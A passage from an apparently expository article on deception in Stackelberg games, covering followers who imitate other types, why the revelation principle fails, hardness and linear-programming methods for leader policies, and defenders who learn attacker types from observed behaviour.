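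This works as described only if the leader must commit to a single action. If she can commit to a mixed strategy, she needs to cooperate only half the time to get a follower with the claimed payoffs to cooperate. She then gets −½, and his true payoff is ½ · (−1) + ½ · (−3) = −2, the same as without the lie. She keeps the whole benefit because he overstated how much he likes cooperation. He can regain a share by claiming less. If he says that mutual cooperation gives him a payoff of 0.01, she must cooperate about 99% of the time to keep him cooperating, and both end up close to −1.

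The follower in this game cannot commit to an action, but Nguyen and Xu observe in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games* that imitating another type can serve him as a form of commitment. In their example, a couple chooses between opera and basketball. The leader gets 2 if both go to the opera and 1 if both go to basketball, the follower gets 1 and 2 respectively, and neither gets anything if they go separately. If the follower is honest, the leader commits to the opera, and he joins her because he would rather do that than go alone. If he pretends that he will go to basketball whatever she does, she commits to basketball and his payoff rises from 1 to 2.

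In this case the leader loses what the follower gains, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma both gain. Imitation is also harder for the follower in the prisoner's dilemma. Once the leader has committed to cooperating, the follower could get a better payoff, 0, by defecting, but he must keep cooperating to pass as the other type.

### Why the revelation argument fails

A leader who understands this can design a policy that gives followers a reason to take on a useful disguise. Suppose a company wants an employee to come to the office and earns 1 if he does and nothing if he stays at home. It has a spare parking space, which it can offer him at no cost. The employee is equally likely to be type A, who prefers to work at home but would love a parking space, or type B, who likes the office and does not drive. Type A's payoffs are as follows:

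| | Comes to the office | Stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| **Parking space** | 2 | 3 |
| **No space** | 0 | 1 |

Type B gets 1 from coming in and 0 from staying at home, with or without the space.

The company announces that anyone who says he prefers home gets no space and stays at home, and anyone who says he likes the office gets a space and comes in. Each response is a best response for the type reported. A type A employee, who prefers home, gets 1 if he is honest. He lies because saying he likes the office gets him 2, even though he then has to come in like someone who enjoys it. A type B employee, who likes the office, is honest because that gets him 1 and lying would get him 0. Everybody comes to the office and the company earns 1, but it cannot use the reports to tell the types apart.

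No incentive-compatible policy comes close to this. Type A prefers to stay at home whatever the company does about parking, so home is the only response the company can list for a report of A. If type A reports honestly, the company earns nothing from him and at most 1/2 on average. A lottery cannot help, because type A would stay at home under every outcome. The company can earn 1/2 by giving everyone a space, and nobody then gains by lying.

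Following the usual proof of the revelation principle, the company would give type A directly what he used to get by lying, which is a parking space and a day at the office. The company cannot list that outcome for a report of A, because an employee of type A with a parking space prefers to stay home, where he gets 3 instead of the 2 he gets at the office.

The construction works whenever a follower who lies still plays a best response for his true type. When type A deceives the trusting patrol, the defender divides her time equally and he attacks area 1, which is a best response for both types. She can therefore list that outcome under both reports, and each type then reports honestly and gets the same payoff as before.

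In the parking example, the gap can be arbitrarily large. If 99 employees in 100 are of type A, the policy under which employees lie still earns the company 1, while the best policy under which they all report truthfully earns 0.01. Followers can even imitate a type that never occurs, as long as the policy has an entry for it. Gan and colleagues use this in one of their proofs that the best policy is hard to compute. In the game they construct, the leader earns nothing from any honest follower, and all her income comes from followers who pose as a type with probability zero.

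The failure does not contradict Myerson's extension of the principle to followers who also choose actions. In his model, the employee would claim to like the office, take the parking space and stay at home. The company could then earn at most 1/2, which an honest policy would achieve. The additional 1/2 comes entirely from the assumption that an employee who lies about his type then behaves as that type would.

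### Whether the pretence will last

Gan and colleagues justify their focus on imitation by calling it the simplest and most natural way to deceive, and they expect it to be the most common in practice. Nguyen and Xu add that an attacker can easily imitate another type, and they see studying imitation as a first step towards understanding deception more generally.

Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) give the most specific defence of assuming that an attacker keeps imitating the same type, in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*. The defender cannot distinguish an attacker who consistently behaves like another type from one who really is that type. If he later switched back to his own best response, she would realise that he had misled her, and the interaction would become more complicated. They therefore leave such switches out of the model, but acknowledge that an attacker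 might gain more by switching.

Birmpas and colleagues point out that a leader might also detect a deception during the learning stage if the follower's responses could not come from any set of payoffs. For example, no payoffs could make a poacher strictly prefer area 1 when the leader patrols that area 40% or 60% of the time, but area 2 when she patrols area 1 half the time. A follower can avoid such contradictions by copying a complete type.

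The argument from exposure is weaker where the leader does not watch the follower closely. *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games* (Chen, Deng and Li, 2022) gives the example of an online shop that sets personal prices from its customers' past purchases. Some customers have started to manipulate their profiles, for instance by changing credit cards. A perfectly rational shop may fail to notice for a while because it deals with huge numbers of customers. But the shop may then also fail to notice when a customer stops imitating another type.

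In other applications, the follower has little reason to keep imitating another type once he has what he wanted. Gan and colleagues suggest that their model could help with exams for large online courses, where a student might hide his ability in order to get a test he prefers. Once he has an easier test, he will usually want to do as well on it as he can.

The defender's payoff in the poacher game depends heavily on the assumption. Suppose she uses the policy that was worth 0.2475, but type A can report B and then attack wherever he likes. He reports B, faces an equal division of patrols, attacks area 1 and gets 1. The defender gets 0 from him and −0.005 from type B, for an average of −0.0025, which is slightly less than she would have got without asking for a report.

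No other policy can rescue her, even if she uses lotteries. Let v(x) be what type A gets from his own best response when she patrols area 1 with probability x, which is the larger of 3 − 4x and 4x/3 − 1. Let u_A(x) and u_B(x) be what she gets when each type makes his own best response to x. For every x from 0 to 1,

u_A(x) ≤ ½ − ½v(x)

u_B(x) ≤ −½ + ½v(x).

For example, when x is at most 3/4, type A attacks area 1 and both sides of the first inequality equal 2x − 1. The second inequality holds with equality at x = 1/2, where u_B is 0 and v is 1.

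Suppose now that she draws x from one lottery after a report of A and from another after a report of B, and that the poacher sees x before he attacks. Both inequalities still hold if every term is replaced by its average over the relevant lottery. Adding them gives

E[u_A] + E[u_B] ≤ ½(E_B[v] − E_A[v]),

where E_A and E_B are averages over the lotteries for reports of A and B. The right side is half of what type A would gain by posing as type B. It cannot be positive if he is honest, so the defender's two payoffs add up to at most 0. (In the language of optimisation, the ½ is the multiplier on type A's truth constraint.) Concealing x would not help her, because the poacher would respond to its average. Nor would a policy under which he lies, because the revelation principle holds for a follower who is free to act. The most she can earn is 0, which she gets by dividing her time equally and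 asking nothing. Her entire gain from asking depended on the poacher keeping up his act.

The threat of exposure does not restore that gain by itself. Suppose the poacher returns every season, and the defender treats him as type A for good once she catches him out. He gets 1 in the season when he drops the disguise. After that, the worst she can do is patrol area 1 three quarters of the time, which holds him to 0. He would also have got 0 each season by being honest, so he loses nothing by being exposed. A longer trial period would deter him. He loses 0.8 in each trial season at three fifths if he acts like type B, so over two seasons he loses 1.6, more than the 1 he could gain from a single surprise attack.

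## Computing a leader's policy against imitation

With two types of poacher and two areas, the patrol could find her best policy by hand. In a larger game she needs a computer, and Gan and colleagues study how much a computer can help. A policy lists a strategy and a response for each report, and the leader also has to predict which report each type will make. These depend on one another, so she cannot settle them one at a time.

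An algorithm is *fast* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the game. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for a large family of famous problems for which nobody has found one. An algorithm's *approximation ratio* is the share of the best possible payoff that it guarantees in every game. Shares make sense only if payoffs cannot be negative, so the results on approximation assume that the leader's payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

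### A leader who earns only from liars

Finding the best policy is NP-hard, and so is finding even a rough approximation. The proof uses the *maximum independent set* problem, which is to find a network's largest set of points in which no two points are linked.

Gan and colleagues turn any such network into a Stackelberg game. Each point v becomes a follower type, and all these types are equally likely. There is one further type, which we can call the decoy, with probability zero. The follower has three actions, and the leader earns 1 if he takes action 1 and nothing otherwise. The decoy always prefers action 1. The leader has a strategy a₀ and two strategies, a_v and b_v, for each point v. An ordinary type v has these payoffs:

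| Leader plays | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a₀** | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| **a_v** | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **b_v** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **a_w, where w is linked to v** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Anything else** | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Action 2 is always better than action 1 for an ordinary type, so the leader can never list action 1 for him and earns nothing if he reports his type honestly. If he poses as the decoy, he must take action 1, and she earns 1. Action 1 gives him at most 0.5, which he gets if she plays a₀.

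A follower of type v will pose as the decoy, for a payoff of 0.5, only if reporting v gives him no more. Action 3 gives him 1 against every leader strategy except a_v, so to make him lie, the leader must play a_v with probability 1 when someone reports v. But then any type linked to v can get 1 by reporting v and will not pose as the decoy. Two linked types therefore never both pose as the decoy, so the types whose lies benefit the leader form an independent set.

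The leader can also make any independent set of types lie. She lists a_v for each type in the set and b_v for each type outside it, always with action 2. The types in the set get 0.5 whatever they report, and by the usual convention they break the tie in her favour. The others get 1 by reporting honestly.

Suppose there are three types in a row, with P linked to Q and Q to R. The leader can get P and R to pose as the decoy, which earns her 2/3. If she tried to earn from all three by listing a_P, a_Q and a_R, P and R would claim to be Q, Q would claim to be P or R, and she would earn nothing.

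A fast algorithm for the best policy would thus find the size of the largest independent set in any network. Independent sets are also hard to approximate, so the best policy is too. With k ordinary types and any ε > 0, no fast algorithm can guarantee 1/k^(1−ε) of the best payoff unless P = NP, so the guarantee cannot be much better than 1/k.

Requiring honest reports does not make the problem easier, as Gan and colleagues prove with a second game, which has no decoy. The leader again earns 1 when the follower takes action 1, but an honest follower of type v does so only if she plays a_v, which gives him 0 whatever he does. If she played this way for two linked types, each would get 0 by being honest and 0.5 by claiming to be the other. A truthful policy can therefore earn from at most one of any two linked types, so the leader must again find a largest independent set. Both results hold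 even when the follower has only three actions.

### Serving the most valuable type

A simple algorithm guarantees a share of 1/|Θ|, where |Θ| is the number of types. This is about as much as the hardness results allow. The algorithm focuses on one type and ignores what the leader earns from the rest.

If reports must be honest, the leader can find the strong Stackelberg equilibrium against each type and multiply her payoff in it by that type's probability. She then picks the type with the largest product and plays her equilibrium strategy for that type whatever the follower reports, so nobody gains by lying. This policy earns at least the largest product, since the other types can only add to it. No truthful policy can earn more from a type than the strong Stackelberg payoff against him, so the best one earns at most |Θ| times the largest product. The leader's policy therefore earns at least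 1/|Θ| of what the best truthful policy earns.

This policy uses the same strategy for every follower, so the Bayesian Stackelberg strategy does at least as well. A leader who does not ask followers for their types therefore gets, in the worst case, as large a share of the best truthful payoff as any fast algorithm can guarantee, although her strategy may be hard to compute.

If lies are allowed, the leader may earn more from a type by getting him to report something false. For each type θ, each report β that he might make, and each pair of responses j^θ and j^β to list under θ and β, she solves a linear program. It chooses x^θ and x^β to maximise U(x^β, j^β), subject to three conditions:

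- j^θ is a best response to x^θ for type θ.
- j^β is a best response to x^β for type β.
- Type θ does at least as well by reporting β as by being honest: V(x^β, j^β; θ) ≥ V(x^θ, j^θ; θ).

The leader does not have to work out the other entries, because she can list x^θ again under every other report, with the reported type's best response to it. Type θ gains nothing from making those reports, since reporting honestly already gives him his own best response to x^θ. With ten types and four actions, she has at most 10 × 10 × 16 = 1,600 small linear programs to solve.

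The algorithm can do much better than its guarantee. In the parking example, it would find that type A comes to the office if he claims to like it and gets a space. Type B comes in under the same policy, so the company earns the full 1, although the algorithm guarantees only half the optimum for two types. With fifty types, it guarantees only 2% of the optimum, and a leader would usually want a better guarantee.

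### An exact method

To find the best policy itself, Gan and colleagues write the problem as a *mixed-integer linear program*, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here the whole numbers are all 0 or 1 and record yes-or-no choices. The variables are:

- x^θ, the leader's mixed strategy after a report of θ;
- p(j; θ), which is 1 if the policy lists response j for a report of θ, and 0 otherwise;
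- y(β; θ), which is 1 if a follower of true type θ reports β, and 0 otherwise;
- w(θ), the leader's payoff from a follower of true type θ.

The program maximises Σ_θ μ(θ) w(θ). For each θ, the probabilities in x^θ add up to 1, exactly one p(j; θ) is 1, and exactly one y(β; θ) is 1. The other constraints, which hold for all types θ, β and γ and all actions j and k, use a very large number M:

1. w(θ) ≤ Σⱼ p(j; β) U(x^β, j) + (1 − y(β; θ)) M
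2. p(j; θ) [V(x^θ, j; θ) − V(x^θ, k; θ)] ≥ 0
3. Σⱼ p(j; β) V(x^β, j; θ) ≥ Σⱼ p(j; γ) V(x^γ, j; θ) − (1 − y(β; θ)) M

The first constraint limits w(θ), the leader's payoff from type θ, to what she actually earns given the report he makes. If he reports β, then y(β; θ) is 1, the term with M disappears, and w(θ) can be at most her payoff from the entry for β. If he does not report β, the term with M makes the constraint so loose that it has no effect. The second constraint ensures that every listed response is a best response for the reported type. The third ensures that if type θ reports β, no other report would give him a higher payoff.

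These constraints still multiply p by x, which a linear program does not allow. The leader can replace each product p(j; θ) xᵢ^θ with a new variable zᵢ^{j,θ}, which must lie between 0 and xᵢ^θ, and require that Σᵢ zᵢ^{j,θ} = p(j; θ). If p(j; θ) is 0, all the new variables for j are 0. If it is 1, they add up to 1 and none can exceed its xᵢ^θ, so each must equal its xᵢ^θ. A leader who wants a truthful policy sets y(θ; θ) = 1 for every type.

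Once the yes-or-no choices are fixed, the problem is an ordinary linear program. The poacher game has four ways to list the responses and four ways for the two types to report, so the defender could find her best policy by solving sixteen linear programs. In general there are n^|Θ| × |Θ|^|Θ| combinations, where n is the number of follower actions. With three types this is 27n³, so doubling the number of actions multiplies that number by eight. The problem is therefore tractable when the number of types is fixed. With ten types and only four actions, there are about 10¹⁶ combinations. Solvers can rule out many of them, but they are not guaranteed to finish quickly.

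The method also needs a finite list of types and a known prior. If each of the follower's payoffs could be anything within an interval, even the follower would have no obvious way to choose his best lie.

### What a lottery adds

The leader can also use a mixed policy, with a lottery for each report. The lottery helps even though her strategy can already be random, because an imitator must make whichever response the lottery draws, and this can make imitation less attractive.

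Gan and colleagues show this with a defender who patrols one of two areas and a poacher of type N, A or B, each with probability 1/3. Each cell lists the payoffs for the defender, type N, type A and type B.

| | Attack on area 1 | Attack on area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Patrol in area 1** | 1; −1; 0; −2 | −1; 1; 0; 1 |
| **Patrol in area 2** | −1; 1; 1; 0 | 1; −1; −2; 0 |

Type N's payoff is the negative of the defender's. He can get at least 0 by reporting honestly, so she never earns more than 0 from him. If she knew she faced type A, she could earn 1 by always patrolling area 1. Both areas would then be worth 0 to him, and he would break the tie by attacking area 1. Likewise, if she knew she faced type B, she could earn 1 by always patrolling area 2.

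Without lotteries, the leader cannot earn a positive payoff from both type A and type B. Type N attacks whichever area she patrols less, so the entry for N must list an area that she patrols at most half the time. Suppose it is area 1. Type A can then get at least ½ by posing as N and attacking area 1, so he must end up with at least ½ whatever he reports. He gains only by attacking area 1 while she is in area 2, so he attacks area 1 and finds it unguarded at least half the time, and she earns at most 0 from him. If the entry for N lists area 2, the same argument applies to type B. Either way, she can earn at most 1 from the other of these two types, or 1/3 on average.

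With a lottery she can use this policy:

| Report | Patrol | Listed attack |
|---|---|---|
| **N** | each area half the time | area 1 or area 2, by the toss of a coin |
| **A** | always area 1 | area 1 |
| **B** | always area 2 | area 2 |

If type A poses as N, he gets ½ when the coin sends him to area 1 and −1 when it sends him to area 2, which averages −¼. (Gan and colleagues give −½, but the payoffs in their matrices average −¼.) He gets 0 by reporting truthfully, so he has no reason to lie, and the same calculation holds for type B. Type N has nothing to gain from lying either, because claiming to be A or B would send him into a guarded area. The defender earns 0 from type N and 1 from each of the others, or 2/3 on average, which is as much as she would earn if she always knew the type.

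She can steer type N without relying on ties by tossing the coin and then announcing that she will patrol one area very slightly less than the other. An imitator must attack that area too. If type A could attack wherever he liked, he would choose area 1 after either toss and get about ½, so the policy would not deter him from misreporting his type.

### One outcome for each action

As with followers who respond freely, the leader needs at most one outcome for each follower action, because she can merge outcomes that list the same response.

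Suppose that after a report of B in the two-type poacher game, the defender tosses a coin and patrols area 1 either 20% or 40% of the time, and lists an attack on area 1 in both cases. She can patrol it 30% of the time instead. If x is the probability that she patrols area 1, type B gets 1 − 2x from attacking it, which averages 0.4 under the coin toss and is 0.4 at 30%. Type A, if he poses as B, gets 3 − 4x, which averages 1.8 under the coin toss and is 1.8 at 30%. The defender's payoff is also unchanged. Area 1 is still a best response for type B, because an action that is best against each of two strategies is also best against their average.

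Merging can make lying less profitable for the free followers whom Gan, Han and colleagues study, but not for an imitator, who takes the listed action anyway.

### The linear program for honest reports

Let zᵢ^{j,θ} be the probability that, after a report of θ, the leader plays action i and the policy lists response j. The best truthful mixed policy maximises

Σ_θ μ(θ) Σⱼ Σᵢ zᵢ^{j,θ} U(i, j)

subject to

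Σⱼ Σᵢ zᵢ^{j,θ} V(i, j; θ) ≥ Σⱼ Σᵢ zᵢ^{j,θ′} V(i, j; θ) for all θ and θ′,

Σᵢ zᵢ^{j,θ} [V(i, j; θ) − V(i, k; θ)] ≥ 0 for all θ, j and k.

The first constraint ensures that no type gains by misreporting, and the second ensures that each listed response is a best response for the reported type. For each θ, the z's are non-negative and sum to 1.

The objective and constraints are linear, and no variable has to be a whole number. With ten types, five leader actions and four follower actions, the program has 200 variables, 90 constraints for honest reporting and 120 for the follower's responses. A computer can solve a program of this size immediately.

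Lotteries had simplified mechanism design before. In *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (2002), Conitzer and Sandholm showed that, without payments, finding the best truthful mechanism is NP-complete if the mechanism must pick one definite outcome for each set of reports, but linear programming can find it if the mechanism may choose outcomes at random. If lotteries never improved the result, solving the linear program would also answer the NP-complete problem quickly, so lotteries must sometimes help unless P = NP.

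One of their examples has three outcomes and a single agent with private information, who is equally likely to be either of two types. The first type values the outcomes at 1, 2 and 0, and the second at 8, 2 and 0. Another agent, who reports nothing, values the third outcome at 4 and the others at 0. Without lotteries, the best truthful rule selects the second outcome for the first type and the first outcome for the second type, for an average total value of (2 + 8)/2 = 5. Selecting the third outcome for the first type would give a higher total of 4, but he would get 0 from it and would lie to get 1. If a coin toss decides between the second and third outcomes for him, he gets 1 on average and has no reason to lie. The average total value rises to (3 + 8)/2 = 5.5.

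However, Conitzer (2026) notes in *Open problem* that randomised mechanisms would be unacceptable in many real applications. Without payments, finding the best deterministic mechanism is NP-hard even if only one agent reports.

### Why allowing lies makes the problem hard again

The revelation principle holds for the mechanisms that Conitzer and Sandholm study, so a designer loses nothing by considering only truthful rules. When followers can imitate other types, this restriction may leave her much worse off. But if she lets followers lie, finding the best mixed policy is as hard as finding the best policy without lotteries.

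The game with the decoy shows this again. Ordinary type v poses as the decoy only if he gets at most 0.5 by reporting honestly. A lottery can keep his honest payoff that low only if the leader plays a_v for certain in every outcome. Any type linked to v can then get 1 by claiming to be v, as before.

Lotteries make the truthful problem easy because a mixture of two truthful policies is also truthful, but a mixture of two policies that induce different lies may induce neither lie. Take two linked types, P and Q. One policy gets P to pose as the decoy, another gets Q to do so, and each policy earns the leader 0.5. If she tosses a coin between the policies after the follower reports, each type expects 0.75 from reporting honestly, because his own entry gives him 1 under one policy and 0.5 under the other. Posing as the decoy still gives him 0.5, so both types report honestly and the leader earns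 nothing.

A leader who faces many follower types must therefore choose between a policy she can compute and one that may earn her more. In the decoy game, the best truthful policy is easy to compute but earns her nothing, because she gains only from followers who misreport their types.

With few types, the leader can solve a linear program for each combination of reports the types could make and keep the best policy. She does not need to fix the follower's responses as well, because the policy can use lotteries. There are four combinations for two types and 27 for three, however many actions the follower has. With many types, she can use the algorithm that serves a single type, which guarantees at least 1/|Θ| of the optimal payoff for mixed policies too.

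### Results in random games

The examples so far were built to make deception costly or honesty expensive. To see how much deception matters in less contrived games, Gan and colleagues generated games at random. They drew every payoff evenly from between 0 and 1, and then blended each follower type's payoffs with the negative of the leader's:

V ← (1 − α)V − αU.

The players' payoffs are unrelated when α is 0, and the follower gains exactly what the leader loses when α is 1. When α is 0.5, for example, an outcome worth 0.8 to the leader and originally 0.6 to the follower becomes worth 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 to the follower.

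The experiments compared the best policies, with and without lotteries and with and without the honesty requirement, to three benchmarks: the Bayesian Stackelberg strategy, naive trust in the follower's reports, and what the leader would earn if followers always told the truth. Most of the games had five types and five or ten actions for each player, and each result is an average of 50 runs. Some results are missing because the computation did not finish within an hour.

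All the policies designed against deception earned the leader clearly more than the Bayesian Stackelberg strategy. Even the truthful policies came very close to what the leader would earn from honest followers, and the policies that allowed lies earned even more in almost all the experiments.

More surprisingly, trusting the reports usually reduced the leader's payoff only slightly. Gan and colleagues suggest that some lies help her and offset the harmful ones, as in the prisoner's dilemma where both players gained from the follower's deception. The differences between the approaches were largest when α was around one half. As α approaches 1, all types come to have nearly the same payoffs, so it matters less which type a follower claims to be. When α is near 0, the follower's interests are not opposed to the leader's, so a lie that helps him is less likely to hurt her.

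Adding actions soon made the differences small, except that the Bayesian Stackelberg strategy still did worse. Adding types widened them. As the number of types grew towards fifty, the payoff from naive trust fell much faster than the payoff from the best truthful mixed policy. Since that policy is also the one a linear program can find, it is the practical choice when there are many types.

The leader also lost noticeably more by trusting reports when the types differed in hostility, as in one experiment where half the types had α at one half and the other half had a different value. A real patrol may well face such a mixture, with some people who only want to make money and others who want to do damage. Naive trust did well in games where every type was equally hostile and the payoffs were otherwise independent, so those results offer the leader limited reassurance.

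### Doing without favourable ties

The policies in these experiments assume that an indifferent follower does what the leader wants. To test how much the results depend on this assumption, Gan and colleagues required each policy to make the follower prefer both the intended report and the intended action by at least ε. The follower's payoffs lie between −1 and 1. The table shows the leader's payoff as a share of her payoff without this requirement, averaged over 100 runs.

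| Policy | ε from 0.00001 to 0.001 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No lotteries, lies allowed** | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| **No lotteries, truthful** | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| **Lotteries, lies allowed** | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| **Lotteries, truthful** | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| **Lotteries, truthful, larger games** | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

The first four rows are for games with five types, ten leader actions and five follower actions. The larger games have fifty types and twenty actions for each player. The leader loses almost nothing with a margin of 0.001 and 2% or 3% with a margin of 0.01. With a margin of 0.1 she loses between a fifth and two fifths, and in a few games no policy can provide the margin. Gan and colleagues include the 0.1 column only for illustration, since nobody would use so large a margin just to break ties. These random games place no restrictions on the leader's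 strategies, so the results do not cover defenders with fixed schedules, such as the air marshals, for whom small adjustments may not be enough.

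## Leaders who learn the type from behaviour

A defender can rarely ask an attacker what he would gain from a raid, but she can try different strategies and watch where he strikes. Each attack shows which target he prefers under that strategy, so after enough trials she can work out her best commitment against him. Many algorithms choose the trials so that she needs only a few, but they assume that the attacker always gives his true best response. In *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, Gan and colleagues ask what happens if he does not.

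### Trials as questions

In their example, a defender has one guard for two targets, A and B. She loses 1 if an attack succeeds and nothing if the guard stops it. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A, 1 from a successful attack on B, and nothing from a failed one. If she guards A with probability c and B the rest of the time, the expected payoffs are:

| | Attack on A | Attack on B |
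|---|---|---|
| **Defender** | c − 1 | −c |
| **Attacker** | 3 − 3c | c |

An honest attacker strikes A when c is below 3/4 and B when it is above. The defender can find this switching point by repeated halving. She first tries c = 1/2 and sees an attack on A, so the switching point must be higher. Next she tries the value halfway between 1/2 and 1, and so on. After ten trials she knows the point to within 0.001. She then guards A three quarters of the time and B one quarter. The attacker is indifferent and breaks the tie in her favour by attacking A, so he gets 3/4 and she gets −1/4.

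She learns from the trials only where he switches, which depends only on how much he values A compared with B. If A is worth v times as much to him as B, he switches at v/(v + 1). Running the trials therefore amounts to asking him for v, and he answers through his attacks. If he switches at 1/2, he has in effect reported that v is 1, and she cannot tell him from an attacker who really values the targets equally. She then guards each target half the time, and he attacks A and gets 3/2, twice his honest payoff, while her payoff falls to −1/2.

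Lying lowers his payoff during the trials. When she tries c = 5/8, for example, he has to attack B for 5/8 although A would give him 9/8. But he gains 3/4 in every round after she settles on a strategy. Gan and colleagues leave losses during the trials out of their model because they expect a good algorithm to finish quickly and the defender to use the result for a long time.

A bigger lie would backfire. If he behaved as though A were worth only half as much as B, she would guard B two thirds of the time and expect him to attack it. He would have to attack B to keep up the lie, and would get only 1/3.

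### Why the defender learns nothing useful

The attacker makes the game look *zero-sum* by claiming to value both targets equally, meaning that whatever one side gains the other loses. The best commitment in a zero-sum game is a *maximin strategy*, which gives the leader the highest payoff she can guarantee whatever the follower does. In the example, she guards each target half the time, which guarantees her −1/2. She could have worked this out from her own payoffs without running any trials.

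Gan and colleagues prove that this always happens in security games where the defender can assign her guards to any targets. Whatever the attacker's true type, one of his best lies leads her to a maximin strategy. To see why, let u\* be the payoff she can guarantee, and consider the strategy that guards each target only as much as she needs to get at least u\* if he attacks it.

The attacker can make her choose this strategy by claiming payoffs opposite to hers, with a small adjustment in some cases where she leaves a target unguarded. No other lie gives him a higher payoff. If another lie led her to a strategy under which he attacked some target t and did better, she would have to be guarding t less than before, because his payoff from t depends only on how often she guards it. Her payoff from an attack on t would then be below u\*, and she would never commit to a strategy that gives her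 less than she can guarantee.

If the defender's maximin strategy guards every target some of the time but none all of the time, every optimal lie by the attacker leads her to play that strategy. The attacker then needs to imitate only one type, an attacker who wants to do her as much damage as possible. A defender can hardly rule that type out in a security game.

### Changing the response to what she learns

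The lie succeeds because the defender always plays the best response to the type she has inferred. She can instead commit in advance to a strategy for each type she might infer, as in the imitation model of the earlier sections. Suppose the attacker either values A three times as much as B (type 3) or values both equally (type 1). If he behaves like type 1, she can guard A 50% of the time and B 49% of the time, and leave the guard idle 1% of the time. A real type 1 then strictly prefers to attack B. A type 3 attacker posing as type 1 must also attack B, which earns him 0.51. He would get 0.75 by being honest, so he no longer has a reason to lie.

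The leader should not make the same adjustment after every result. If she learned that the attacker was type 3 and cut B's protection from 0.25 to 0.24, he would get 0.76 from attacking B and 0.75 from attacking A. He would therefore switch to B, and her payoff would fall from −0.25 to −0.76.

Without a prior over types, the leader might compare policies by her payoff against the worst type, but no policy can beat naive trust by that standard. Trusting whatever she learns already guarantees her u\*, and no policy earns her more than u\* against an attacker whose payoffs are the opposite of hers.

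Gan and colleagues therefore compare her payoff from each type with what he would have given her if he had been honest. Let û(θ) be her strong Stackelberg payoff against type θ. The *efficiency* of a policy is the lowest value, over all types, of

(her actual payoff from type θ) / û(θ).

A ratio like this needs nonnegative payoffs, so we add 1 to each of the defender's payoffs in the example. Her expected payoff is then the probability that her guard is at the attacked target. She would get 3/4 from an honest type 3 attacker and 1/2 from an honest type 1 attacker. If she trusts what she learns, she gets 1/2 from both types, so the efficiency is (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. If she guards the targets equally after seeing type 1 behaviour but lists an attack on B, the efficiency is 1.

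Efficiency can never exceed 1. If the follower's type is the one that would give the leader the most when honest, then whatever type he imitates, she gets at most her best payoff against the imitated type, which is no higher than her best payoff against his true type. But the efficiency figure depends on the constant we add. If we add 2 instead of 1, the efficiency of naive trust in this game rises from 2/3 to 6/7, although the game itself hasn't changed.

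### Building the policy one type at a time

The algorithm of Gan and colleagues tests whether any policy reaches a given efficiency ξ. The defender can then find the highest possible ξ by repeated halving. Each test has five steps:

1. Compute the strong Stackelberg strategy against each type, and her payoff û(θ) from it.
2. Sort the types from the highest û(θ) to the lowest.
3. Take the types in that order. For each target i, find the lowest coverage hᵢ at which an attack on i gives her at least ξû(θ) and no earlier type would rather attack i than take the entry he already has.
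4. List the target that the current type would most like to attack under these coverages. Guard each target with probability hᵢ or with its strong Stackelberg coverage, whichever is lower.
5. Check whether the finished policy reaches ξ. If it does not, no policy does.

Suppose we add a type 2, who values A twice as much as B. Honest attackers of types 3, 2 and 1 would give the defender 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2. The highest efficiency she can reach is 8/9, and the algorithm gives this policy:

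| Type | Coverage of A | Coverage of B | Listed attack | Defender's payoff | Share of honest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 2/3 | 1/4 | A | 2/3 | 8/9 |
| **2** | 2/3 | 1/3 | A | 2/3 | 1 |
| **1** | 1/2 | 4/9 | B | 4/9 | 8/9 |

No type gains by lying. Type 3 gets 1 by being honest or posing as type 2, and 5/9 by posing as type 1. Type 2 gets 2/3 by being honest or posing as type 3, and 5/9 by posing as type 1. Type 1 gets 5/9 by being honest and 1/3 otherwise.

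The difficulty is keeping type 3 from imitating type 2. With only one guard, the defender cannot protect A more than two thirds of the time and still have type 2 attack it, so type 3 can always get a payoff of 1 by imitating him. She could list an attack on B for type 2, but this would halve her payoff from him. She therefore gives type 3 the same protection of A as type 2. The algorithm gives her only what ξ requires, so the last entry is lower than it needs to be. She could guard B half the time there without giving any type a reason to imitate another. If she trusted what she learned, all three types would behave like type 1, and the efficiency would be 2/3.

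The method can also handle large problems. With 5,000 types and 500 targets, it took about eight minutes on an ordinary computer, not counting the time to compute the strong Stackelberg strategies.

### Why truthfulness costs nothing here

In the parking example, the company earned much more from a policy that led to lies than from any truthful one. That cannot happen in these security games when the defender maximises efficiency. The algorithm's policy is always incentive compatible, and no policy has higher efficiency, even if it leads attackers to lie.

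To prove this, start with any policy that has an efficiency of at least ξ, and replace its entries with the algorithm's entries one at a time, in the sorted order. When the defender replaces the entry for type θ, there are three groups to consider:

- Earlier types are already honest, and step 3 of the algorithm ensures that the new entry does not tempt them.
- Type θ himself now prefers to be honest. Whatever target i he attacked before, perhaps while lying, she must have guarded it with a probability of at least hᵢ. Otherwise her payoff from him would have been below ξû(θ), or an earlier type would have wanted to make the same report. The new entry lets him attack his favourite target at coverage h, which is at least as good for him.
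- Later types may switch to the new entry. If they do, she gets at least ξû(θ). Since their own û is no higher, this is still at least a share ξ of what they would have given her honestly.

After the last replacement every type is honest, and the efficiency is still at least ξ.

The company could not do this, because it had no way to make a type A employee prefer the office. A defender can set the protection of each target separately and leave guards idle, so she can make the listed target the attacker's true favourite. Leaders in general Stackelberg games lack this freedom, and Gan and colleagues prove that finding the most efficient policy there is NP-hard. The proof for security games also relies on the ratio for later types, so it does not show that a defender who maximises her average payoff under a prior can induce truthful reports without lowering that payoff.

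### A policy for unknown types

The algorithm needs a finite list of types. For a defender who has no such list, Gan and colleagues suggest a heuristic based on *quantal response*, a model of imperfectly rational people who choose better options more often but not always. The defender plays the strong Stackelberg strategy x for whatever type she infers. That type is often indifferent between several targets, and instead of always listing the one she likes best, she draws one of them at random. The probability of drawing target i is proportional to

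exp(φ U(x, i)),

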